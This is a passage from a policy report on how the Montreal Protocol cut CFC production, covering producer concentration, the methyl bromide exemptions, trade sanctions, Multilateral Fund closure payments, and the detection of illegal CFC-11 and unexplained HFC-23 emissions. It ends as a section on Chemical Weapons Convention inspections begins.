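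The announcement changed what governments thought possible, because it showed that the largest producer considered a world without CFCs technically feasible. It also gave customers a reason to hurry. In December 1988 Hoechst, the biggest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out. CFCs accounted for only 0.5 per cent of its turnover. In March 1989 the European Community and the United States each backed ending CFC production by 2000. The next month Hoechst set itself a deadline of 1995, and the German government then pressed for the same date across the Community.

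The companies acted partly under political and public pressure. Hoechst made its first announcement in response to a German parliamentary commission that had called for a 95 per cent cut, and Greenpeace was campaigning against the company throughout. But with so few large producers, one firm's decision could remove a government's main reason for resisting limits.

### Methyl bromide: fewer firms and a slower phase-out

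Having few producers was not enough to make the Montreal Protocol work quickly. If it had been, the treaty should have dealt with methyl bromide even faster than with CFCs. Methyl bromide is an ozone-destroying gas that farmers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting, mainly for strawberries and tomatoes in the United States. When the parties took it up in the early 1990s, cutting its use was one of the fastest ways to reduce ozone loss.

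Gareau names five producers involved at the start: Great Lakes Chemical and Ethyl Corporation in the United States, Rhône-Poulenc and Atochem in France, and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. Lyday reports in *Bromine*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's minerals yearbook for 2003, that three companies accounted for 75 per cent of world production. By either count, methyl bromide had far fewer important producers than CFCs.

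At first the United States pushed for a quick end to methyl bromide, because its own clean-air law already required one. In 1992 it proposed that industrialised countries stop using the chemical by 2000. France and Israel, which both had large producers, opposed any international restriction, and the parties agreed only to a freeze. In 1997 they agreed to phase it out by 2005 in industrialised countries and by 2015 in developing ones.

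The next year the treaty's expert committee on methyl bromide reported that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of its uses. American growers still wanted to keep it because they feared losing sales to foreign competitors who could use it for longer, above all in China. The US government took up their case, and in 2003 its delegation warned that refusing its request for exemptions could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported international agreements. The parties gave way and allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the year use was supposed to end. That was about two-fifths of what the country had used in 1991.

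The methyl bromide producers had no reason to help because, unlike the CFC makers, who expected to sell the chemicals that would replace CFCs, they had no substitutes to market. Gareau quotes Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the expert committee, who said that the industry therefore had "no business interest in alternatives". Some producers who joined the committee tried to make it conclude that no alternatives existed. CorpWatch's *Methyl Bromide Working Group*, a campaigner's profile of the industry's lobby group, describes how the three biggest producers built alliances with growers to keep the chemical in use. Olson's theory allows for this kind of organised resistance.

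Besides profit, the two cases differed in how widely the cost was shared. The cost of giving up CFCs was spread over millions of refrigerators, cars and computers. About half of all American methyl bromide went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries, so the growers had a lot at stake and knew who their allies were. The rules for methyl bromide were also looser. To keep using CFCs after the deadline, a country had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government could ask for an exemption if losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption", and it largely judged that for itself.

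Scientific doubt may also have helped the chemical's defenders. During the 1990s, researchers lowered their estimate of its power to destroy ozone from 70 to 40 per cent of CFC-11's. Because the cases differ in so many ways, the comparison can't show that profitable substitutes were decisive for CFCs, but it does show that having only a handful of producers isn't enough to make a phase-out quick.

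The methyl bromide rules did partly work. By 2007 the exemptions for the United States had fallen to just over 5,000 tonnes, about a fifth of its total use in 1991, while those for the European Union came to only 700 tonnes. Users and producers had together delayed the phase-out by years, mainly in the United States.

### Few firms or profitable substitutes

The strongest case that small numbers mattered is that they made coordination easier. Thirteen firms could share the cost of safety tests they all needed. Steed could try to persuade his main competitors through a single trade association. Governments could learn what was feasible by talking to a few companies, and could follow most of the world's output from the reports of nineteen. DuPont was so large that its change of position altered the prospects of the whole market, which no firm with 2 per cent of production could have done.

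But the small number of producers can't explain when they accepted limits. The industry was about as concentrated in 1975 as in 1986, and for most of those years its leading firms used their position to delay regulation. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy in 1980 to fight the EPA's plans. In 1986, the firms came to expect that resisting limits would cost them more and accepting them would earn them more.

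The explanation based on profitable substitutes fits the timing better and also fits methyl bromide, but it does not easily explain the controls on some other chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. Halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, destroy ozone even more powerfully than CFCs. Industrialised countries stopped making them by 1994, before any chemical replacement was fully on the market. This was possible because owners of existing stocks managed them better and stopped releasing halons needlessly in tests and training. In 1990 the parties added methyl chloroform, a solvent, to the treaty over the chemical industry's objections.

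Companies that used CFCs as solvents found their own alternatives. Electronics companies such as AT&T and Nortel replaced CFC-113 with other cleaning methods, or changed their production so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, while chemical companies were still looking for a replacement to sell. European makers of spray cans likewise switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the HCFCs that the CFC producers had offered them. A phase-out therefore needs an acceptable alternative, but not necessarily one that the original producers profit from.

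The CFC producers were later disappointed, but their expectation of profit had already weakened their opposition when the treaty was most fragile. DuPont lost much of its solvent business, Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce, and governments soon limited HCFCs too. German refrigerator makers had almost entirely abandoned Hoechst's preferred substitute by 1996, but by then the industrialised countries had stopped producing CFCs for nearly all of their own uses.

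The two explanations also depend on each other. DuPont and ICI could expect high prices for substitutes because few other companies had the money and skill to make them. If fifty firms had been able to make HFC-134a as easily as CFC-12, competition would have lowered its price and removed much of the reward for supporting a treaty. The concentration that mattered most was therefore in the market for substitutes, and it existed because they were hard to make. Maxwell and Briscoe count the large producers as joint winners from the treaty. They identify the main losers as small producers that could make CFCs but not the substitutes, especially those in developing countries.

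## How the Montreal Protocol limited production and drew in new producers

DuPont, ICI and Hoechst controlled only their own CFC production. Even if they agreed to limits, countries with small, fast-growing producers could keep expanding production, and others could build their first CFC plants. The Montreal Protocol therefore needed rules to cap existing producers' output and discourage new producers.

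### Why the limits fall on production and trade

According to McDonald, less than 2 per cent of CFCs and halons escaped during production. Most of the gas escaped later, when people used products, tested them or threw them away. A limit on emissions would have had to cover every repair shop, dry cleaner and scrapyard. McDonald explains that negotiators chose to regulate each country's production, consumption and trade because the users were too widely dispersed to monitor or control.

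The treaty limited only national totals, so each government could decide how to stay within them. The European Community restricted its manufacturers and negotiated a voluntary agreement with aerosol makers to cut their CFC use by 90 per cent by the end of 1990. Japan licensed production, imports and exports, and gave tax breaks to companies that installed equipment to reduce emissions. Canada proposed bans on particular uses, such as food packaging.

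### How the treaty adds up different chemicals

A tonne of one CFC can do more damage than a tonne of another, so the limits apply to weighted totals. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), a measure of how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, which has an ODP of 1. In UNEP's *Article 3*, the treaty's definitions of production and consumption become two weighted formulas:

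Production = the sum, over all chemicals in a group, of net tonnes produced × ODP

Consumption = production + imports − exports, all weighted in the same way

CFCs and halons form separate groups, so a country can't offset an excess of one by cutting the other. Japan's 1986 CFC shipments, which McDonald lists by chemical, illustrate the weighting. Shipments equal production only if stocks don't change, which is assumed here.

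| Chemical | Tonnes | ODP | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 29,401 | 1.0 | 29,401 |
| CFC-12 | 38,203 | 1.0 | 38,203 |
| CFC-113 | 63,578 | 0.8 | 50,862 |
| CFC-114 | 1,613 | 1.0 | 1,613 |
| CFC-115 | 130 | 0.6 | 78 |
| Total | 132,925 | | 120,157 |

If Japan had also imported 2,000 weighted tonnes and exported 12,000, its consumption would have been 110,157.

Under the 1987 terms, Japan's production would have had to fall to 80 per cent of the 1986 total by 1993, or 96,126 weighted tonnes. Japan could have met this limit by halving its use of CFC-113 to clean electronics, without giving up any of the CFCs in refrigerators or foam. The limit for 1998 was 50 per cent, or 60,079 weighted tonnes, and Japan would have exceeded it by about 9,200 tonnes even if it had given up CFC-113 altogether. The weighted total let each country begin with whichever uses were cheapest to replace,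 but a deep enough cut required replacing the difficult ones too.

### Starting the treaty and moving production

UNEP's *Article 16* required ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption before the treaty could take effect. The European Community's ratification did not count in addition to those of its members. Neither eleven small countries nor a few large ones could therefore start the treaty alone. In the terms of Barrett's model, no state had to pay for cuts until a large coalition existed.

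The parties also gave large consumers extra weight in later decisions. Under the 1987 text, as printed in Britain's Treaty Series, the parties could vote by a two-thirds majority to deepen the cuts for chemicals already on the list, provided that this majority represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision bound every party, including those that voted against it, so a small producing state could not hold up the others. A group of the largest consumers could still block deeper cuts.

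Another rule, called industrial rationalisation, let production move between countries, because the cuts would leave some plants making too little to run profitably. Suppose a firm made 20,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in one country in 1986 and 60,000 in another. A 50 per cent cut would leave its plants with 10,000 and 30,000 tonnes. If the first country transferred its allowance to the second, the firm could close the smaller plant and make all 40,000 tonnes at the larger one. The transfer would not change either country's limit on consumption.

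The 1987 text gave the right to transfer production only to parties that had produced less than 25,000 weighted tonnes in 1986, though they could transfer it to or from a party of any size. The amended text, published by Japan's trade ministry, METI, extends this right to any party. The rule suited multinational companies, and it meant the number of plants and producing states could fall faster than output.

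### Trade with countries outside the treaty

The Protocol was one of the first environmental treaties to use trade sanctions, according to Kelly's evaluation for the World Bank, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2004). UNEP's *Article 4* sets out the original measures, which took effect in stages.

From 1 January 1990, parties could no longer import CFCs or halons from non-parties. This mattered most to countries that planned to make CFCs for export. The treaty could take effect only once its members accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, so a producer outside it could sell to a third of the old market at most. Taiwan reacted in November 1987, within months of the signing, by taking eight CFCs off a list of chemicals it was encouraging local companies to produce, although Formosa Plastics still planned to start production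 in 1989.

Restrictions on exports to non-parties followed in 1993. The original treaty banned these exports only for developing countries that had joined. Industrialised parties could still sell to non-parties, but could no longer subtract those sales when calculating their own consumption. The European Community, for example, made 371,795 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986 and exported 111,449, which leaves 260,346 tonnes of consumption if imports are ignored. If a third of the exports had gone to non-parties, the new rule would have raised that figure to about 297,500 tonnes. The Community would then have had to choose between supplying these customers and supplying its own. The parties later extended the ban, and UNEP's amended version prohibits every party from exporting to non-parties from 1993.

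A country that imported all its CFCs would therefore lose its main suppliers if it stayed out of the treaty. It could join, find substitutes or build its own plant. To make building a plant harder, the treaty required parties to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties. It also barred parties from giving new subsidies, loans or guarantees for exports that would help non-parties build CFC plants.

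The next measure covered goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties had three years to draw up a list of these goods. A year after the list took effect, every party that had not formally objected to it had to stop importing the listed goods from non-parties. The ban threatened manufacturers that had never made CFCs. A country with a small CFC industry and a large refrigerator industry now had exporters who wanted it to join.

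The treaty required only a study of whether it would be feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as televisions and computers. A non-party could also escape the import bans if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. The penalties therefore targeted countries that kept producing and using CFCs freely, and they became more costly as more of those countries' trading partners joined the treaty.

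### Why China and India stayed out at first

The treaty threatened developing countries' trade but also gave them extra time. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year, known as Article 5 parties, could delay each cut by ten years as long as they stayed below that level. Their later limits would depend on their average consumption in 1995–97, or on the 0.3-kilogram ceiling if that was lower, so they had little reason to hold back before then. Industrialised producers could also exceed their production limits by 10 per cent, and later by 15 per cent, partly to supply these countries, which reduced the need for new plants.

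The ceiling was high enough to offset much of the reduction the treaty required. China and India had almost two billion people in 1989, so at 0.3 kilograms per person they could have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, or nearly three-quarters of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the reporting Western and Japanese companies made in 1987. Neither country had joined by 1989, and McDonald thought both were waiting to see what help they would get.

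The best account of China's decision to join is Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which draws on interviews with officials. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would put its factories, most of them new, out of business. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to switch. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the treaty would otherwise shut their products out of foreign markets.

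China's review of costs and benefits focused mainly on trade, but the ministries agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. China had strong bargaining power because it was already the developing world's largest producer and could expand quickly. In 1989 it proposed an international fund and, with India, lobbied for it. The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990, and China ratified the amended treaty a year later.

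In 1991 China imported 40 per cent of the CFCs it used, which helps explain why it wanted both membership and money. The 1993 export ban would have hurt it badly if it had stayed out of the treaty, but probably not for long. After joining, China expanded its own production so much that imports met only 5 per cent of its needs by 1997. It could presumably have done the same outside the treaty, though with less access to foreign technology. The export ban therefore put less pressure on the countries most likely to become large producers than on those that could not make CFCs.

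Joining the protocol did not reduce China's output at first. According to the World Bank (2014), China's use of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12 per cent a year between 1986 and 1997. By 1996 industrialised countries had almost stopped making halons and CFCs, which left China as the world's largest producer, with 34 per cent of the remaining output of ozone-depleting substances in 1997. It also began exporting to South-East Asia. India's industry also grew. Two Indian companies had made CFCs in 1981, and the business news site Trellis later named four as the country's largest producers: Chemplast Sanmar, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, Mafatlal Industries and SRF.

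### Paying factories to close

The Multilateral Fund pays a developing country's "incremental costs", meaning the difference between what a phase-out costs and what the country would have spent anyway. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs it. At first the Fund paid for one project at a time, usually at a company that used the chemicals.

This approach worked badly in China. In 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting substances was 94 per cent above its own voluntary target, and its consumption was 65 per cent above. The environment agency had little experience of such projects and kept local inspectors out of them. Ministries had a reason to exaggerate how much of these substances their industries used, because higher figures could bring more money. More than 1,000 small foam makers received nothing from the Fund, and many didn't know that it existed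 or that they were supposed to stop using CFCs.

From 1997, local environmental bureaus collected data and inspected factories to check it. The Fund also began paying to phase out whole sectors, starting with China's halons in 1998 and then CFC production. The government now set a national production limit, lowered it each year, and divided it into quotas that companies could sell to one another or back to the state. Companies also bid for closure money by naming a price per ODP-weighted kilogram for closing all or part of a production line. Officials accepted the lowest offers until that year's budget ran out.

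In 1999 the Fund's committee agreed to pay for closing CFC production in China and India, according to its report to the parties, published by UNEP. The environmental news site edie reports that China's share was $150 million over ten years. India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole* reports that India lowered its demand to $101 million, the developed countries offered no more than $59 million, and the two sides settled on $82 million.

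| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Annual CFC production | 50,000 tonnes | 23,000 tonnes |
| Closure grant | $150 million | $82 million |
| Grant per tonne of annual production | $3,000 | $3,565 |

India obtained almost a fifth more per tonne. It was to receive $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. Spreading out the payments let the donors withhold later ones if a country fell behind.

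The World Bank managed the Chinese programme and released money based on results. Inspectors verified the reductions and certified that companies had dismantled their old equipment. China met its first binding limit in 1999, when it froze CFC production at the 1995–97 average.

China's last CFC plants closed in the summer of 2007, two and a half years before the 2010 deadline. China Daily's *China honors promise to phase out CFC* (2007) reported that the six remaining producers, two in Jiangsu province and four in Zhejiang, had signed an agreement to stop. It put their capacity at 122,000 tonnes, more than twice the 55,000 tonnes China produced at its peak in 1998. If both figures are right, much of that capacity must have been idle. The government ordered companies to demolish their equipment by 15 August, according to Mongabay's *China to ban ozone-depleting CFCs* (2007).

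The World Bank reports that all six plants closed on 1 July, while UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative* reports that five closed and about 550 tonnes of annual production remained. On either count, legal production had fallen by about 99 per cent or more since 1998. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) records that the Fund later changed its agreements with China and India to allow some CFCs for medicines. Illegal production still took place after 2012 despite the closures.

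The Fund used the same approach for HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. By 2013 China made 92 per cent of developing countries' HCFCs, so an agreement with one state could cover nearly all of their output. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) describes an offer of up to $380 million to end China's production by 2030, with verification before each new round of funding. China also agreed to retire unused capacity. Plants that took the money could not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit.

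### Did payment and trade bans succeed where concentration could not?

Most of the fall in CFC production came before the Fund had paid for the Chinese and Indian closures. UNEP's *Report Of The Nineteenth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* put the drop in world production and consumption between 1986 and 1999 at 84 per cent. Nearly all of this drop must have come from the industrialised countries, because developing countries had not yet reached their first limit. The large Western and Japanese firms, their governments and the available alternatives explain it better than the Fund does.

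The Fund's closure agreements mattered more for the growth they prevented than for the production they ended. If China's CFC production had kept growing by 12 per cent a year from its 1998 level, it would have passed 150,000 tonnes by 2007. No agreement among the original producers could have stopped this growth, and shortages elsewhere would have given new plants more customers.

The effect of the money is harder to separate from that of the trade bans. The bans were already in the treaty when China refused to sign it, and China joined soon after the parties created the Fund. Zhao and Ortolano conclude from this and from their interviews that the Fund was the main incentive. That may overstate its role, because Chinese officials were still asking for money in the 1990s and had reason to stress its importance. These officials also wanted China to look like a responsible power, and the environment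 agency saw the treaty as a way to gain authority over other ministries. The ministries that favoured joining would also have had a much weaker case without the threat to refrigerator exports.

Money and trade bans did not always work, even together. China waited about a decade to join the 1992 amendments, which added methyl bromide to the treaty. The Fund could pay to replace CFCs because replacements existed, but China's agriculture ministry and tobacco monopoly feared that the alternatives to methyl bromide would not suit Chinese farms. China stayed out even though this made it ineligible for most of the Fund's help with testing those alternatives.

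Donors were also less reliable than the treaty suggested. In December 1994 the Fund was almost $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects because some countries had paid late. According to Zhao and Ortolano, some experts believe rich countries slowed their payments once developing countries had joined. Chinese officials pushed for an early phase-out partly because they feared the money would stop.

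Paying producers to close plants cost much less than paying users to change. By June 2026 the Fund had approved about $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The agreement to close every CFC plant in China, then the world's largest producer, accounts for about 3 per cent of that sum. The World Bank's fourth phase-out project in China, which covered foam, air conditioning and other uses as well as CFC production, received $440 million from the Fund.

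Having few producers therefore still helped, though by the late 1990s the producers that mattered were a few factories in a few developing countries. China could give its CFC makers quotas and check that they complied, but it struggled even to contact its foam makers. The Fund could also negotiate with China and India one at a time. If fifty developing countries had built CFC plants, the Fund would have needed fifty agreements, and each government could have held out for a better price, as India did.

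## Smuggled CFCs and the hidden CFC-11 production after 2012

Some customers would still buy CFCs after a plant closes. People have broken the treaty's rules on a large scale at least twice. In the 1990s, traders smuggled CFCs, many of them made in factories that were still allowed to produce them. After 2012, someone made large amounts of CFC-11 that no government reported.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

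After the 1996 deadline, people in industrialised countries still owned millions of cars and refrigerators that ran on CFC-12. Developing countries could still make CFCs, and Russian plants kept running past the deadline. Traders bought CFCs cheaply in Russia, China and India and sold them to dealers and repair shops in Europe and the United States, where scarcity had raised the price, as had an American tax. Many labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty did not limit recycled ones. Rough estimates from the time commonly put illegal imports into the United States at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, or 4 to 8 per cent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that American plants made in 1986.

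In 1997 the parties amended the treaty to require a licence for every import and export of controlled chemicals, whether new, used or recycled. False labels became riskier, because customs officers could now ask for the licence and governments could compare the exporter's records with the importer's. Smuggling continued, increasingly into developing countries as their own limits took effect.

Import and export licensing can't detect CFCs that never cross a border. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2019) found no evidence from customs seizures of significant illegal trade in CFC-11 in recent years, although unexpected emissions of the gas had by then continued for more than five years.

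### How scientists noticed the extra CFC-11

Foam makers used CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and the trapped gas leaks out over decades. Scientists use the term "bank" for CFC-11 that has been produced but has not yet escaped into the air. After production officially ended in 2010, emissions should have fallen slowly as the bank emptied.

Two networks, one run by NOAA and the other by an international group of universities and institutes, measure CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Scientists can work out global emissions from these measurements because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys the gas. A CFC-11 molecule lasts about 52 years on average, so the amount in the air would fall by 1.9 per cent a year if nobody released any more. *Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) gives the actual decline as 0.8 per cent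 a year from 2002 to 2012, so new emissions were replacing about 1.1 per cent of the gas each year. From 2014 to 2018 the decline was only 0.5 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about 1.4 per cent and must have risen by roughly a quarter.

Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues published the discovery in *Nature* in May 2018. They estimated that emissions in 2014–16 were 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002–12, plus or minus 5,000. A change in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11 concentrations, by altering how quickly the gas reached the stratosphere. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown at the same time, which pointed to a new source in the north. Later estimates that corrected for the winds still gave a rise of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 7,000.

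### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations measure the global total well but can't easily locate a source, because the gas has mixed with other air by the time it reaches them. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used two stations much closer to industry, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan.

The level of CFC-11 at these stations rises when polluted air arrives and falls when clean air comes in from the ocean. The researchers used weather records and computer models to trace which areas each batch of air had crossed in the preceding days. If air from Shandong repeatedly carries extra CFC-11 and air from Korea does not, the source is probably in Shandong. The models compare many such episodes to produce the map of emissions that best fits all the measurements.

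Rigby's team reported in 2019 that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Chipperfield and colleagues later put the share at 60 per cent, plus or minus 40. The margin is wide because the calculation divides one uncertain increase by another.

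Nobody has located the source of the remaining emissions. The two stations can detect emissions from eastern mainland China, the Korean Peninsula and western Japan, but not reliably from the rest of China. Rigby told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that scientists did not monitor "a huge swath of the planet", including India, Africa and South America. Regions with adequate monitoring showed no other significant increase, so the remaining emissions probably came from elsewhere in China or from a country without stations nearby.

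### How much production the emissions implied

Old foam was the first possible explanation other than new production, since demolishing buildings or crushing refrigerators can release CFC-11 quickly. TEAP tested this explanation under a range of assumptions, and even under the most extreme, old foam did not release enough gas. The foam was also mostly in the wrong regions. About 70 per cent of the insulating foam made before 2006 was in Europe and North America, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summaries of presentations by members of the assessment panels*.

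TEAP concluded that factories had probably gone back to using new CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Most of the gas stays in the foam, so production had to be much larger than emissions. For every 1,000 tonnes that escape during manufacture, at least 3,000 remain in the foam. At that ratio, an extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions would require at least 52,000 tonnes of production. TEAP's own estimate of production, from a model that compared the measurements with the falling emissions expected from old foam, was 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year.

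From 2013 to 2017, this adds up to between 200,000 and 350,000 tonnes worldwide. China's legal production of all CFCs had peaked at 55,000 tonnes a year.

The motive was probably the price of the legal alternative. Many foam makers had replaced CFC-11 with an HCFC, which became scarcer and more expensive when developing countries' limits on HCFCs began in 2013. Switching back to CFC-11 took only slight changes to the recipe. TEAP saw an offer to sell it for $2,200 a tonne, and at that price 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes would bring in $88 million to $154 million a year. China's whole grant for closing its CFC plants was $150 million. The comparison is loose, because some of the new production may have been outside China and sales are not profit, but the reward for breaking the ban was substantial.

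### Many small plants or a few large ones

TEAP examined 22 ways of making CFC-11 and considered two kinds of plant the most likely sources. One was a very small plant with minimal equipment, making between 100 and 2,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11 good enough for foam. The other was a large existing plant that normally made permitted refrigerants and had spare capacity.

The number of producers would have been very different in each case. Even at 2,000 tonnes each, it would take 20 small plants to reach the low estimate of 40,000 tonnes, and at 100 tonnes each it would take 700 to reach the high estimate. TEAP thought it unlikely that a large number of very small plants had produced all of the CFC-11, though some may have contributed. A single large plant might have made 50,000 tonnes or more.

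After governments sent in more information, TEAP added in a footnote that it also considered the large-plant route unlikely, because authorities monitored such plants for compliance. It still listed the route among the most likely because it was technically feasible. The air measurements gave a total and a region, but they couldn't show how many plants were involved.

Reporters and campaigners investigated the buyers of CFC-11. In June 2018 *The New York Times* reported that factories in Shandong were making or using the gas. The next month the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, published *Blowing It*, in which 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces confirmed using CFC-11 in foam. Company staff had little reason to invent an illegal practice, so their statements are good evidence that the use was widespread. They are much weaker evidence of the quantity involved,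 and they do not show who made most of the gas.

### China's response and the fall in emissions

In November 2018 the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. Without naming any country, they also asked all parties to enforce the phase-out and to report anything that might explain the emissions (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXX/3*).

China made a formal submission to TEAP and later supplied more detail, as did the European Union, Japan, Mexico, Russia and the United States. In March 2019 China held a workshop in Beijing on strengthening monitoring and law enforcement, and invited members of the panel. Chinese authorities also inspected companies in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. The inspectors found some illegal production, but much less than the air measurements implied.

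Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) summarises the global estimates by Montzka's team and the estimates for eastern China by Sunyoung Park and colleagues.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

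Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, plus or minus 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. This uncertainty is smaller than the margins in the table because much of the uncertainty in each year's total comes from not knowing the exact lifetime of CFC-11. A different lifetime would raise or lower all the yearly totals together and hardly affect the change between them. Eastern China accounted for 60 per cent of the fall, plus or minus 30.

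The fall in emissions doesn't prove that all illegal production had stopped by 2019. Without illegal production, emissions should have been lower in 2019 than in 2008–12, but nobody knows precisely how fast old foam leaks. NOAA estimates that emissions in 2019 were still 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above the expected level. Some of that excess would come from the new foam, which will go on leaking for decades.

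It is also unclear how much of the fall the discovery caused. Factories that make CFC-11 can release carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12. Park's team found that emissions of these two gases from eastern China began to fall before those of CFC-11, and Chipperfield and colleagues date the drop in CFC-12 emissions to around 2016. Some producers may therefore have cut back before Montzka's paper appeared. Publicity and enforcement could still have kept them from starting again and stopped others.

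The damage to the ozone layer was small because the emissions did not last. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the emissions will delay the layer's global recovery by five to 16 months, and the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by up to about three years.

### Potential producers and hidden producers

Officially, nobody was making CFC-11 for foam in 2013, but many companies still could. TEAP estimated that plants in Argentina, China, Mexico, Russia, the United States, Venezuela and the European Union had spare capacity they could have converted to CFC-11, although only China and the European Union had enough for the largest quantities. Small plants could be built almost anywhere the raw material was available.

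The treaty's reporting system was badly suited to finding hidden plants, because governments don't report plants they don't know about or don't want to admit to. Paying a few known firms to close had stopped those firms' production, but it gave the parties no way to detect new producers that replaced them.

Measuring CFC-11 in the air worked regardless of the number of producers. It also didn't require the producers' honesty or China's permission, since the stations that located the source were in South Korea and Japan. The method relies on CFC-11 escaping into the air and staying there for decades, and it is not at all clear that AI leaves a comparable trace.

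However, the method was slow. Emissions began to rise in 2013, and the first public report came five years later, when much of the production had already taken place. The method also identified only the provinces, so someone with legal authority in China still had to find the plants. If very small plants did make a large share of the gas, finding them would have taken hundreds of local inspectors. China's environment agency had failed at a similar task in the 1990s, when it tried to reach foam makers.

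### Unexplained emissions in 2025 and 2026

A larger gap has since opened between the reports and the air measurements for another gas, HFC-23. Factories produce it unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant and raw material. HFC-23 does not destroy ozone but is an extremely powerful greenhouse gas. Parties to the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Protocol, must destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

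TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) compares reported HFC-23 emissions with air measurements. Governments reported that factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and released 1,003. Other known sources might add 500 to 2,500 tonnes. Air measurements show emissions of about 14,000 tonnes, which leaves more than 10,000 unexplained. If all the unexplained gas came from the factories that reported generating HFC-23, they released about half of what they generated, not the reported 4 per cent. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23* found a similar gap for 2023 and could not attribute it to any known source.

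The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) questions some of the national reports on HFC-23. Argentina, China, India and Mexico told the Multilateral Fund that they had generated the gas in 2024, but only China reported releasing any. The agency doubts that the other three released none, because even plants with the best equipment leak some of the gas. Unreported releases from those three countries can't explain much of the gap between reported and estimated emissions if most of the gas came from China. Scientists traced 40 per cent of global emissions in 2023 to eastern China, according to The Daily Climate's *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*, a summary of an Inside Climate News investigation.

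HFC-23 is harder than CFC-11 to reconcile with the view that having few producers solves the problem. HCFC-22 comes from large industrial plants whose locations TEAP has listed, and most of the developing world's production is in one country. Yet after several years of trying, the parties still haven't explained where the HFC-23 comes from.

Some legal emissions are also a problem. Negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making others because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects losses of 3.6 per cent for the rest of the century if nothing changes, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Those losses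 could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by 6 to 11 years, far longer than the illegal CFC-11 will.

The parties discussed these gaps in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they asked for more analysis of HFC-23 and encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on new monitoring stations for the regions that lack them, partly because they disagreed about how the stations would operate in the host countries. They also postponed until 2027 a decision on better licensing and measures against illegal trade.

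## How the Chemical Weapons Convention watches thousands of chemical plants

Monitoring stations could detect the hidden CFC-11 because the gas escapes and stays in the air for decades. Chemical weapons usually leave no such trace until someone uses them, so a government could make nerve agent in a closed plant and store it for years without stations in other countries detecting it. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore depends on declarations and inspections. By August 2025, OPCW inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference.

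### What makes a chemical a weapon

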